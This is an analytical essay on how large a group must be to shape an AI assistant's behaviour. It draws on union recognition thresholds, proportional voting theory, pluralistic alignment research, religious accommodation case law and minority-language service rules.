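France lets several unions represent the same workers. To be "representative" in a company, a union needs at least 10% of the valid votes in the first round of the latest staff elections, whatever the turnout. It must also have existed for at least two years, be independent and publish its accounts, among other conditions. The minimum is 8% of votes at the industry or national level.

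A French union that meets the threshold for representativeness can negotiate, and a further threshold determines which agreements bind everyone. A company agreement is normally valid if the unions that sign it won more than 50% of the votes cast for representative unions. If they won more than 30% but not a majority, they can ask for a staff referendum.

Five national confederations passed the 8% threshold in the 2025 count. The CFDT had about 27%, the CGT 22%, Force Ouvrière 15%, the CFE-CGC 13% and the CFTC just under 10%, so a 10% threshold would have excluded the CFTC. The count takes place every four years.

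India's Industrial Relations Code, in force since 21 November 2025, sets two support thresholds for workplaces where several unions are active. A union supported by at least 51% of the workers on the employer's register becomes the sole negotiating union. If no union reaches 51%, the employer must set up a negotiating council made up of unions with at least 20% support each. Recognition lasts three years, or up to five if both sides agree.

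To compare the three approaches, suppose that in a company of 1,000 workers, unions A, B and C have 420, 320 and 160 supporters, and the other 100 want no union. In France those 100 do not vote for any list, so the unions get 46.7%, 35.6% and 17.8% of the vote.

| System | Who represents the workers |
|---|---|
| United States | A or B, after a runoff, represents all 1,000 |
| India | A and B sit on a negotiating council; C is left out |
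| France | A, B and C all negotiate, and any two can sign a binding agreement |

The American system lets the employer bargain with a single union, but it leaves up to 680 workers with a union that was not their first choice. The French system includes nearly everybody, but the employer may have to satisfy rival unions that have reasons to outbid each other. It also gives C influence out of proportion to its size, because C can form a majority with either of the other unions. The Indian system avoids some of these problems by excluding C, even though almost one worker in six supports it.

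Exclusive representation makes most sense where one agreement has to cover everyone. A developer that offers each religion its own setting doesn't need to choose among them or make them negotiate together. It would need something like the French arrangement only if several groups wanted conflicting changes for everyone.

To be registered in India, as opposed to recognised, a union needs as members at least 10% of the workers or 100 workers, whichever is less, and never fewer than seven. The percentage keeps the requirement manageable in small workplaces, and the cap of 100 stops it from growing with the workforce in large ones. A similar cap would keep a percentage rule within reach of small groups on a service with a billion users, though, like any fixed number, it would need a good check that the people counted are real.

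### The International Labour Organization's view

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, supervises treaties that protect the right to form unions and to bargain. Its Committee on Freedom of Association accepts that a state may set a minimum membership for forming a union, provided the figure is reasonable and does not hinder new unions. The Committee has accepted a minimum of 20 members, but it considers a requirement of 50 founding members, or of 30% of the workers concerned, obviously too high.

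The ILO's supervisors are more tolerant of thresholds for bargaining. They accept exclusive representation if an independent body certifies the union, a majority of workers in the unit choose it, and rivals can ask for a new election after a reasonable time. But where no union reaches the required majority, they want the existing unions to be able to bargain at least for their own members. In the United States, an employer can refuse to bargain with a union that lost its election, even if the union seeks to represent only its own members.

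This closely resembles European bodies' advice on religions, which is that the right to exist should be easy to obtain, while privileges may have stricter requirements. The fallback for minority unions goes further. A group that cannot show enough support to decide for everyone still has a claim on behalf of its members, and for an AI developer that would usually be a claim to an accommodation for those members.

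### Whether the leaders speak for the members

A successful ballot shows that workers wanted a union when they voted. It is weaker evidence that they want what the union's leaders later demand, and it becomes weaker still as workers leave and are replaced. The Heritage Foundation's *Unelected Representatives*, which uses data up to 2015, reports that 94% of American union members had never voted for their union, mostly because they took jobs in workplaces that already had one and were never asked to vote on it. The foundation is a long-standing critic of unions, and not having voted for a union is different from opposing it.

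American workers can remove a union if 30% of the unit petitions for a vote and a majority of votes cast go against the union, but they have to organise this themselves. In France, regular elections test a union's support without workers having to organise a challenge. This is a good reason for a developer to let a group's standing expire after a few years unless the group renews it.

Federal law also requires local American unions to elect their officers by secret ballot at least every three years. Only members may vote, so non-members in the bargaining unit cannot help choose the people who bargain for them. The union still owes them a duty of fair representation, which protects them from hostile treatment.

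Regular elections still cannot show what members think about a particular demand. Members of the religious body might trust their leaders on doctrine but disagree with them about whether an assistant should work on Saturdays. A developer could follow the model of the French referendum by accepting the leaders' signature as enough to open talks, then asking the members before switching on any setting that would apply to them by default.

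## Thresholds derived from proportional representation

Legislators chose most of the numbers in the last few sections. Slovakia's Parliament, for example, could have required 40,000 members instead of 50,000 without changing anything else in its law. Voting theorists instead derive a threshold from the number of places to fill, though somebody still has to choose that number. If people are choosing 20 principles, a group containing a twentieth of those people can claim one principle.

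### Justified representation

Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, studied elections in which each voter approves as many candidates as she likes and a fixed number win. The candidates can be people, but they can equally be principles for an AI system. With n voters and k places, the winners provide justified representation as long as no group of voters meets all three of these conditions:

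- It contains at least n/k voters.
- Its members all approve the same candidate.
- None of its members approves any of the winners.

With n voters and k places, each place corresponds to n/k voters. At most k separate groups of that size can exist, so there are enough places for each group to have one.

A simple procedure always meets the requirement. In each round, the candidate with the most approvals among the remaining voters wins a place, and everyone who approves that candidate is set aside. This repeats until all k places are full. Suppose no member of a qualifying group approved any winner. None of them would be set aside, so the group's candidate would have at least n/k supporters in every round. Each winner would have at least as many, so each round would set aside at least n/k voters. After k rounds, all n voters would have been set aside, including the group's members, which is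 a contradiction.

Choosing the k most popular candidates does not meet the requirement. If 510 people out of 1,000 approve the same 20 principles and the other 490 approve a different 20, the majority's principles take every place.

A finished list is also easy to check. It fails if at least n/k supporters of any one losing principle approve none of the winners. Outsiders could therefore audit a developer's list if the developer published the anonymous ballots.

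### Fifty people out of a thousand

Suppose 1,000 participants choose 20 principles for an assistant, so the threshold is 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50. If 50 of them approve a principle about observing a weekly rest day, the final list must include a principle that at least one of those 50 approves. A group of 49 has no such guarantee, though it may still get what it wants.

Participants who approve the same principle do not have to register as a group or agree about anything else. Suppose 30 participants rest on Saturday and another 30 on Friday. Neither group reaches the threshold of 50 with a principle that names its own day, but they qualify together if all 60 approve a principle about rest days in general. The developer does not have to decide whether they belong to one religion or two, a question that Austrian officials found difficult.

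The threshold of 50 is open to argument. In *Justified Representation*, Casey and Elkind (2025) examine a lower threshold, the Droop quota, which Australia, Ireland and Malta use in national elections. It is the smallest whole number greater than n/(k + 1), here 48. Twenty-one separate groups of 48 would need 1,008 people, so no more than 20 can exist. At 47, there could be 21 groups for 20 places. The simple procedure above protects a group of 48, because 20 rounds would set aside at least 960 people and leave at most 40, too few for another such group, so a developer who uses it has no reason to announce 50 as the threshold.

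Adding principles lowers both thresholds:

| Principles to choose | n/k, for 1,000 people | Droop quota |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 167 |
| 10 | 100 | 91 |
| 20 | 50 | 48 |
| 40 | 25 | 25 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |

The threshold, as a share of voters, depends only on the length of the list. With twenty principles it is 5%, or 50 million people on a service with one billion users. The religious body's two million members are 0.2% of those users, so they would need a list of 500 principles to meet the threshold. A list that long would be hard to read and would probably contain contradictions.

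The threshold is easier to reach on a panel. Collective Constitutional AI had 1,002 participants and produced a public constitution of 75 principles, so a group of 14 would have met the threshold. The 20 believers imagined earlier would have qualified, although they could not have passed that project's test of agreement across clusters.

### What counts as being represented

Those 20 believers might still have gained nothing they cared about, because justified representation requires only that one member of the group approve one winner. If any of the believers also approves a principle of honesty that is on the list, the group counts as represented and the developer can leave out the rest day.

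In the example with 20 places, a single principle that 951 of the 1,000 participants approve satisfies the requirement by itself. The remaining 49 people are too few to form a qualifying group, so the other 19 principles can be anything. Principles with that much support are easy to imagine for an AI system. Justified representation therefore constrains a specification very little unless the vote covers only disputed matters.

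Aziz and colleagues also define a stronger version for larger groups, called extended justified representation. It requires that if at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, at least one of those voters approves at least ℓ winners. In the example, if 100 people agree on two principles, at least one of them must approve at least two of the winning principles. If 250 people agree on five, at least one must approve at least five winners.

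Aziz and colleagues show the difference with 100 voters and three places. One voter approves only c, another approves only d, and the other 98 approve both a and b. The simple procedure chooses a or b, sets all 98 aside, and gives the remaining places to c and d. The extended version requires both a and b, since 98 voters are more than two thirds of the total.

Proportional approval voting meets the extended requirement. It counts a voter's first approved winner as 1 point, the second as ½, the third as ⅓ and so on, and selects the list with the highest total. Finding that exact list takes too long in large elections. A faster method swaps one candidate at a time for as long as each swap raises the total by enough. Casey and Elkind prove that this method meets the requirement even with the Droop quota.

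The extended version does nothing for a group of exactly 50. It is still entitled to only one approved winner, which could be honesty.

### When principles conflict

The proofs assume that any 20 principles can appear on a list together. Suppose 950 participants want the assistant to do routine work whenever a user asks, and 50 want it to put off routine work for everyone from sunset on Friday to sunset on Saturday. If each group approves only its own principle, both groups qualify for representation, but no assistant can follow both principles. If the developer rules out contradictory lists, no permitted list provides justified representation.

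*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as an unsolved problem for AI constitutions, including which conflicts they should contain and what should break ties. Settling each conflict by majority vote would remove the minority's guarantee just where it matters. Where possible, replacing the change for everyone with an accommodation for members is better because it removes the conflict.

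Proportional thresholds thus seem better suited to setting an agenda than to writing binding rules. A developer with time to examine 20 requests a year could set k at 20 and hold a vote on which requests to hear. Two contradictory requests can both get a hearing. The same approach could decide which optional settings to build first.

### Statements that nobody has written yet

A vote on submitted principles can miss wording that would have united a group. Generative social choice addresses this by having a language model write new statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) aims to condense what many people have written into a few statements and to guarantee that no sufficiently large group is overlooked.

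Balanced justified representation is a stricter requirement. Each of the n participants is assigned to one of the k statements on the final list, and each statement serves an equal share of the participants. The list fails if at least n/k participants would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, while each rates their assigned statement below that level. The other statement can be any possible text, including one nobody has proposed.

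This guarantee closes much of the gap in the original definition. With 1,000 people and 20 statements, a popular statement about honesty can represent only 50 people. If 50 believers would give the top rating to a statement about rest days, at least one of them must be assigned to a statement she rates just as highly, though the other 49 have no such guarantee.

The procedure resembles the simple one above:

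1. Find n/k participants and a statement such that the least satisfied of them rates it as highly as possible.
2. Add the statement to the list and set those participants aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining participants until the list is full.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls Fish and colleagues' method the only one so far with verifiable theoretical guarantees of representation. They assume in their proof that the model can perfectly predict how each person would rate a new statement and can always write the best statement for a group. Real models make mistakes, so a developer also needs experimental evidence.

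The current version of the paper reports an August 2024 pilot on abortion policy. One hundred US residents described their views, and the procedure used GPT-4o to produce five statements, each meant to represent 20 people. Three statements supported abortion rights and one opposed them. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement. Eighty-four said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o for five representative statements, the corresponding figures were 78 and three. Most of the success therefore came from the language model, and the voting procedure added a modest improvement. The researchers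 chose the assignment that gave the highest average rating, which raised the scores of both lists.

Fish and colleagues tested for overlooked groups by using each list's statements as alternatives to the other's. The largest group with a complaint had five members for the new procedure's list and nine for the simple prompt's, both well below the 20 needed for a violation. Five alternative statements are too few to establish that no violation exists. As a better safeguard for important decisions, they suggest letting participants vote on one another's statements and adopting the list only if none of these reveals an overlooked group. A developer should do this because it replaces the model's predictions with people's own answers where a mistake would matter most.

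Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, replace the fixed number of statements with a word limit. The threshold then depends on length:

supporters needed = words in the statement × number of participants ÷ word limit

With 80 participants and 160 words, a 20-word statement needs ten supporters and a 40-word statement needs 20. A small group can therefore qualify if it can state its request briefly. The word limit also prevents false balance. If nine people in ten hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, a summary that gives each view equal space would satisfy the basic requirement, but the balanced version gives the first view nine tenths of the space.

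Boehmer and colleagues also prove how the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If its statements attract only 80% of the best achievable support, and it makes no other errors, a group must be 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as large to be sure of a place. A weak model therefore raises the threshold, in this example from 50 to 63, without anyone deciding to.

They tested their system on three sets of drug reviews and one public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. It scored higher on average than four simpler methods on all four datasets. Between 5% and 19% of the alternative statements they sampled still revealed an overlooked group, compared with 13% to 30% for the best simpler method on each dataset. GPT-4o supplied the ratings in place of the original reviewers and residents, so the evidence is weaker than the abortion pilot's.

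### Population-proportional alignment

A different approach is to divide the model's answers instead of the places on a list. Suppose 51% of people prefer one answer to a question and 49% prefer another. Training that pursues the highest overall reward can produce a model that always gives the first. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a method that makes the frequency of each answer reflect how many people favour it. They want it to satisfy four axioms, meaning properties that a fair method should have:

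- Monotonicity: if people rank an answer higher, the model must not give it less often.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model must favour it.
- Population-proportional alignment: each answer's frequency must be at least some stated fraction of the share of people who rank it first.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a limit, which rises with a group's size, on how often the group can get its favourite answer by misreporting its preferences.

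The method uses only comparisons between pairs of answers, so it needs no demographic labels. For each answer, it finds the lowest share of support the answer receives against any rival. Someone who ranks an answer first will choose it in every comparison, so the share of people who rank it first cannot exceed that lowest share. The method then scales these upper limits so that they add up to 100%.

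In this invented example, 60% of people rank the answers A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, A, C, and the remaining 10% rank them C, A, B:

| Answer | Ranked first by | Worst head-to-head result | Frequency after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 64% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 27% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 9% |

Each answer gets at least 91% of its proportional share (1 ÷ 1.10). A perfect match is not always possible, because different populations can produce the same pairwise results.

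Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard training recommended films that beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but it never recommended at least one film that some people ranked first. The proportional method's recommendations beat a random film only 60% of the time, but every film received at least 49% of its proportional share. A setting allows compromises between the two. The conflict is unavoidable because no method can both give minorities a share and always choose an answer that beats every rival by majority vote.

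The results for a small language model were less impressive. On invented questions about favourite colours, the worst-served colour received 9% of its proportional share, against zero under a standard method. On more realistic prompts, with GPT-4.1 simulating the preferences, the figures were 14% against 13% for level of expertise, and 50% against 38% for style. Kim and colleagues present these results as initial evidence that the method scales.

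The theoretical protection against misreporting is also loose. For a group with 10% of the population, the proven ceiling on its favourite answer is 55%. But in the film experiment, the average gain from misreporting was below 0.1 percentage points at one intermediate setting, compared with about six points under standard training.

This approach has no cut-off, but like distributional pluralism, it spreads a minority's answer over everyone's conversations. This is a weakness because a believer who wants the assistant to observe her rest day needs it to do so every week.

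### Serving the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) bases training on the minimum rule, which makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible, regardless of group size. Suppose one answer satisfies a group of 950 people at 0.9 and a group of 50 at 0.4, while another satisfies both at 0.5. The rule selects the second answer, so 950 people lose 0.4 each so that 50 can gain 0.1 each. The result would be the same if the smaller group had only five members.

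That principle is attractive when a group's essential interests are at stake, but poor for matters of taste. A recognised group can block an answer for everyone, not just claim its share of a list, so whoever decides which groups to recognise might reintroduce a membership minimum.

A minority's size also affects the results through its share of the training data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an experiment with film reviews in which a majority preferred positive reviews and a minority preferred concise ones. The worst-off method brought the minority close to parity with the majority only when the minority made up at least about 20% of the data. Below that, the model had too few examples to learn what the minority wanted.

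Mukherjee and colleagues reduce the problem by using everyone's ratings to learn the traits that groups have in common, and each group's own ratings only to learn how much weight it gives each trait. This improved win rates by up to 20%. The method should help a small group most where its preferences resemble other people's, but that is also where the group least needs separate standing.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that hardly cares from one split between strong opposing views, because both can produce a 50–50 result. Any method meant to protect people with strong objections has to tell these apart. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough, and the second takes little extra effort to collect.

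### Splitting groups and copying options

Justified representation counts the people who approve a principle, not the organisations they belong to, so dividing 50 supporters into two organisations of 25 changes nothing. But a group of 100 can gain by dividing its votes. If all its members approve the same two principles, the basic version guarantees them only one approved winner, whereas if half approve only the first principle and half only the second, each half is guaranteed one. The extended version removes most of this incentive by guaranteeing the united group two approved winners.

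Hiding approval is harder to prevent. The 50 believers count as represented if even one of them approves honesty. If they all leave honesty off their ballots, they become an unrepresented group, and the list must include another principle for them. They lose nothing by doing this, because honesty will win anyway. Casey and Elkind cite results showing that proportionality and immunity to strategic voting can be impossible to combine. Balanced assignment weakens this tactic, since a popular principle can no longer represent everyone who likes it.

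Adding a copy of an option can change the result even when every voter is honest. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in an idealised setting, the usual way of training a reward model ranks answers much as the Borda count does. An answer's score is its average success against the alternatives, so the outcome depends on which alternatives people compare.

Suppose 50% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 20% rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 80 to 20, and A ties with C. Now somebody adds a reworded copy of C that raters like exactly as much as the original:

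| Answer | Average success, three answers | Average success with a copy of C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 57% |
| B | 55% | 63% |
| C | 35% | 40% |

The winner changes from A to B although nobody's opinion has changed. B does well against C, and the copy makes that comparison count twice. Supporters of B could therefore win by submitting variations on C, an answer they don't like. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that copying and slightly altering AI responses is relatively easy. Duplicates can also arise by accident, since language models often produce the same answer in different words.

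*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that standard training is vulnerable to near-duplicate answers and offers a correction that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-duplicates split the weight that one answer would get, so adding one barely changes the other scores. In the table, counting C and its copy as one answer would restore A's lead.

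Procaccia and colleagues illustrated this with descriptions of Paris, using a language model to play raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under standard training, romance had the highest average score at first, but art did after they added near-duplicates. With the correction, adding them hardly changed the scores. They designed the example to show the problem and do not claim to know how often it occurs in practice.

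The correction also depends on a measure of similarity, which the developer chooses. Software might treat the sunset and midnight versions of the rest day as near-duplicates, although they are different requests. The religious groups concerned should be able to challenge such a decision.

### How many people it takes to measure a group

A longer list can bring the threshold down to ten people out of 1,000, but ten people are poor evidence of what a larger group wants. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage near 50% is:

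margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ number of members asked)

| Members asked | Margin of error (percentage points) | Panel needed if the group is 1% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 14 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 385 | 5 | 38,500 |

A group that makes up 1% of the population would have about ten members on a 1,000-person panel. If five of them support a change, actual support in the group could be from about 19% to 81%. Demographic balancing can ensure that the group gets its ten places, but an estimate based on ten answers is still imprecise. Reducing the margin of error to five points would take about 385 panel members from the group.

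Strong agreement is easier to establish. If ten randomly sampled members all support the change, a developer can be 95% confident that at least 74% of the group does. That may justify building an optional setting, but hardly switching it on by default.

Sampling also makes the threshold less exact. In the example with 20 principles, a group with 4% of the population would have 40 members on the panel on average, but by chance it would reach 50 about 7% of the time. A group with 6% would fall short of 50 about 8% of the time. The difference between 49 and 50 members is meaningful if the 1,000 participants are deciding for themselves. If they represent a larger population, a developer should investigate further when a group falls just below the threshold.

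The least expensive way to learn more about a group is to survey its members directly. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, asking 385 randomly chosen members gives the same precision as a general panel of 38,500 people, and 385 is still enough if the group is only 0.1% of the population. If the group has fewer than 385 members, the developer can survey all of them. The developer still has to verify membership, which can put members of persecuted groups at risk.

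## Accommodating groups that are too small to qualify

A small group may fall below every threshold even when a developer knows exactly what it wants. Some claims should still succeed because they belong to an individual believer or rest on a people's relation to its own culture. For most other requests, the best reason to consider the group's size is that many accommodations require about the same resources whether ten people use them or ten million.

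### One believer's claim

Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness in Indiana, made sheet steel until his employer closed the foundry and moved him to a department that built tank turrets. Every other department with openings also made weapons, so he asked for a layoff, and when the company refused he quit. Indiana denied him unemployment benefits. A fellow Witness at the company had told him the work was not "unscriptural", and the state's highest court saw his objection as more a personal philosophical choice than a religious belief.

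The leading U.S. case on such claims is the Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Review Board of the Indiana Employment Security Division* (1981), which Thomas won with one judge dissenting. The court held that judges should ask only whether he quit because of "an honest conviction" that his religion forbade the work. The constitution also protects beliefs that other members of a religion reject, and judges are in no position to decide which of two Jehovah's Witnesses understands their faith better. The court relied on *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), in which a woman who refused to work on Saturdays won unemployment benefits without the court having to consider how many people shared her religion.

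The state can refuse to exempt someone with a sincere belief if refusing is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling interest. Indiana argued that paying people who left their jobs for personal reasons would cause widespread unemployment and drain the benefit fund. The court disagreed, partly because there was no evidence that many people faced Thomas's dilemma. When each exemption adds to the cost, a claim from a member of a small group is easier to grant.

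*Employment Division v. Smith* (1990) later ended the general constitutional right to exemptions from neutral laws that apply to everyone, though it did not overrule the unemployment cases. Employers have a separate duty under a statute. *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), brought by a postal worker who would not work on Sundays, held that an employer must accommodate a religious practice unless the burden would be substantial in the overall context of its business. That test does not depend on how many people share the belief either.

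British courts required evidence of a disadvantaged group in the case of Nadia Eweida, a Coptic Christian who worked at check-in for British Airways. The airline sent her home without pay in September 2006 for refusing to hide a small cross. She claimed indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one religion at a particular disadvantage. A tribunal found no evidence that anyone else among some 30,000 uniformed staff had ever asked to wear a cross visibly. In *Eweida v British Airways Plc* (2010), the Court of Appeal held that a disadvantage to one person was not enough. Some identifiable section of the workforce, "quite possibly a small one", had to share it.

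The Court of Appeal worried that if it were enough for fellow believers to exist somewhere in society, employers would have to anticipate beliefs they had never heard of, some of them perhaps invented. It acknowledged that counting only actual colleagues would leave a solitary believer without protection, a result Parliament had avoided in disability law. The worry about unfamiliar beliefs is reasonable for rules that an organisation writes in advance, but it is much weaker once somebody has asked for an exemption, as Eweida had.

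Eweida then won by five votes to two at the European Court of Human Rights, in *Eweida and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013). The judges weighed her wish to show her faith against the airline's wish to project a corporate image. Her cross was discreet, and nothing suggested that colleagues' turbans and hijabs had harmed the brand. The airline had also relaxed its rule in 2007, so the ban cannot have been crucial.

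Two other applicants in the case lost because of how their requests would affect other people. Shirley Chaplin, a nurse, also wanted to wear a cross, but her managers feared that a patient might pull the chain or the cross might touch an open wound. Lillian Ladele, a registrar, refused to conduct civil partnerships for same-sex couples. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that losing her job was serious, but allowed her council to put equal service first.

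Like Raz's account of group rights, these cases suggest that an AI developer doesn't need to count how many people share a request if it affects only one user's assistant. Often the developer doesn't need to test sincerity either, since anyone can switch on the rest-day setting. Sincerity would matter if people had a reason to fake a belief to get an exemption, for instance if the exemption gave believers information that the assistant withholds from other users for safety reasons. Even then, Chaplin's case suggests that the developer should consider the danger to others first.

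### A people's claim to its own culture

Indigenous peoples often claim authority over their culture and information about themselves. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) cites more than 370 million Indigenous people and more than 5,000 distinct cultures, an average of about 74,000 people per culture. If a service with one billion users required a group to include 0.1% of them, the group would need one million users, more than 13 times the average culture's entire population.

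The CARE principles are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. According to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, participants drafted them at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018. Authority to control, the most important for standing, means that Indigenous nations set the rules for their data and take an active part in decisions about data that other institutions hold.

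This authority rests on self-determination, which the United Nations affirmed for Indigenous peoples in 2007. A people's right to govern itself does not normally depend on its size. Tuvalu, for example, has roughly 10,000 inhabitants, but it has one vote in the UN General Assembly, as India does.

*IKTRACE* (2026) describes how Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station, rejected companies' offers to buy its recordings and wrote its own licence to govern the use of its language data. The station could refuse because it held the recordings. A people whose songs and stories are already on the web may have an equally strong moral claim but has much less bargaining power, so it would gain more from a formal entitlement.

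Critics ask who exercises this authority. An essay quoted in ArtsJournal's *Should An Indigenous Group Really Be The Sole Arbiter* argues that such policies tend to give power to chiefs and elders, and raises the question of members who disagree or want to change the culture from within. Carroll and colleagues hold that Indigenous peoples decide for themselves who is sovereign and who belongs. That is a good answer to outsiders who want to choose a group's leaders, but it does little for dissenters inside the group. *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, a chapter for data journalists, lists the balance between individual and group rights among the field's "thorny questions".

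A developer can deal with a people's elected government much as with any other government. If rival bodies both claim to speak for a people, it seems best to withhold disputed sacred material until they settle the matter, because the developer cannot take it back once it is released.

It is harder to decide how far a people may restrict others. Carroll and colleagues define Indigenous data broadly, including information about lands, skies and non-human life, and about non-Indigenous people who live in Indigenous communities. They are writing about how institutions govern data. If a developer gave each people the same authority over an assistant's answers, a people's leaders could prevent historians, neighbours and their own critics from learning ordinary facts. This would change the assistant for everyone, and most users cannot vote those leaders out.

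The Smithsonian Institution took a narrower approach in a 2019 directive on its digital collections. The directive identifies sensitive material that may need more care, such as knowledge that belongs to particular clans or that only people with the right training should see. A developer could similarly give a people strong authority over material that its customs restrict or that it shared in confidence, and a right to be consulted about the rest.

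*The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for creating dialect resources with language models, extends the CARE principles to dialect communities because they have similar concerns about data extraction and misrepresentation. Most dialect communities, however, have no government or recognised right to self-determination. They can reasonably ask a developer not to caricature their speech, but a claim to control all use of the dialect is much weaker. Accepting it would make it hard to refuse the same power to any group with a distinctive culture.

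### Language services and fixed costs

Translating a ballot costs about the same for 100 voters as for 10,000. Laws on public services in minority languages therefore often require a minimum number of speakers.

Section 203 of the US Voting Rights Act requires some states and local governments to run elections in a minority language as well as in English. Where it applies, all election information available in English must also be available in the other language, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *About Language Minority Voting Rights*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Section 203 Language Determinations* sets out the test for a county, which has to meet both conditions:

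- More than 5% of its voting-age citizens, or more than 10,000 of them, belong to the language group and have limited English.
- The share of those citizens with less than a fifth-grade education is above the national rate.

A whole state can qualify only through the 5% test, and on Indian reservations a separate 5% test applies.

Finland's Language Act makes a municipality bilingual if its Finnish-speaking or Swedish-speaking minority reaches 8% of residents or 3,000 people. Helsinki is bilingual because it has far more than 3,000 Swedish speakers, though they make up well below 8% of its population.

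| Rule | Minimum share | Minimum number | Population at which the two are equal | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 203, counties | More than 5% | More than 10,000 | 200,000 voting-age citizens | Every 5 years |
| Finnish municipalities | 8% | 3,000 | 37,500 residents | Every 10 years |

The share is the easier threshold to meet in places with populations below the figure in the fourth column, while the number is easier to meet in larger places. Fixed cost explains the number better than it explains the share. A county with 20,000 voting-age citizens must provide a translation for just over 1,000 people, which costs perhaps ten times as much per person as a translation for 10,000. But Congress wanted to end the exclusion of these voters as well as spend efficiently on translations, and a twentieth of the electorate can easily decide a local election.

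The American test also counts people by need instead of membership. Cale (2025) explains in *California and Section 203s Origins* that amendments in 1982 and 1992 limited the count to citizens who don't know enough English to take part in elections. A developer should likewise count the people who would use a setting, not everyone enrolled in the group.

Even a large group may not qualify under Section 203, which covers only Spanish, Asian, American Indian and Alaska Native languages. A county with 50,000 Haitian Creole speakers therefore has no duty to them under the law. For very small languages, Ballantyne, writing for the Center for Applied Linguistics, notes that the list of 331 jurisdictions covered in 2021 sometimes identifies the language group only as "all other American Indian tribes". Officials there have to work out for themselves which languages they must provide.

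Coverage can also end. In 2021, Iowa dropped off the list while Minnesota and Ohio joined it, according to the Native American Rights Fund's *2021 voter language assistance jurisdictions*. The next five-year review is due in December 2026. Finland makes it harder to lose a service than to gain one. A bilingual municipality becomes monolingual only if its minority is below both 3,000 people and 6% of residents, and even then its council can ask to remain bilingual. This makes economic sense because continuing a service costs less than starting one, once the forms are translated and the staff are trained.

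### A rule based on cost

If cost is the reason for asking about size, a developer can calculate the threshold instead of choosing a round number. It should provide an accommodation when

members who would use it × benefit per member > fixed cost

which means that

members needed = fixed cost ÷ benefit per member

In a hypothetical example, a setting is worth $5 to each member who uses it. To be worthwhile, it needs more than 40,000 users if it costs $200,000 to provide, or more than 400 if it costs $2,000. If the developer also spends $1 on each user, the net benefit per user falls to $4 and the thresholds rise to 50,000 and 500.

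A change for everyone also burdens other users. A nuisance worth one cent to each of a billion people adds up to $10 million. A benefit of $5 to each of the religious body's two million members would only just offset that, before counting anything the developer spends.

If a developer measures the benefit by what members would pay, 400 rich people with a mild preference could qualify while 400 poor people with a pressing need could not. The developer should therefore assign the same dollar value to the same kind of need, whoever has it.

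The rule also conflicts with the individual claims above. If a believer's conscience forbids her to use an assistant without a $2,000 change, a $5 benefit is the wrong measure of how much the change matters to her. Under a test like the one in *Groff*, a large developer would probably have to pay, because $2,000 is trivial to its business. But 100,000 such requests would cost $200 million. A developer can afford to take individual claims seriously only if most of them cost almost nothing, so settings that users can adjust themselves are very useful.

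### What cheap steering changes

A developer can often change an AI system's behaviour with a written instruction, whereas a town hall would have to hire staff to accommodate a small group. Researchers already commonly try to steer models towards groups. Wu and Bodhwani count seven works that do this for countries and nine for subgroups. Developers have published little about what it costs to provide and maintain a setting for one group, so the next table uses invented figures.

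| Cost | Custom development | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Building the behaviour | $170,000 | $500 |
| Testing it with members | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Safety review | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $30,500 |
| Members needed at $5 each | 40,000 | 6,100 |

The cost of building the behaviour falls by more than 99%, but the threshold falls by only about 85%, because testing and review cost as much as before. To lower the threshold to 400, the developer would have to test and review the behaviour for $1,500.

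Some of that spending is hard to avoid. The $12,000 for testing would pay 385 members about $31 each to compare the setting's answers with their own views. Even a setting as mild as a rest day needs a safety review, because the assistant might hold back a reminder to take heart medication. Somebody has to decide which reminders should get through.

Several groups can share these costs. A general setting that lets users choose their own hours of rest needs 6,100 users in total, who could come from seven religions with 900 users each. It may need even fewer, because if the setting doesn't name a religion, the developer makes no claim about what that religion teaches and can do less testing with its members. For most small groups, a shared setting would help more than a lower threshold.

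Sharing works less well for small languages because each one needs its own data. Suppose collecting recordings and text adds $20,000 to the cost, and the model still makes so many mistakes that the benefit is only $2 per speaker. The threshold is then $50,500 ÷ $2 = 25,250 speakers, about four times as many as before. Weak data raises the threshold for the smallest languages by both increasing the cost and reducing the benefit.

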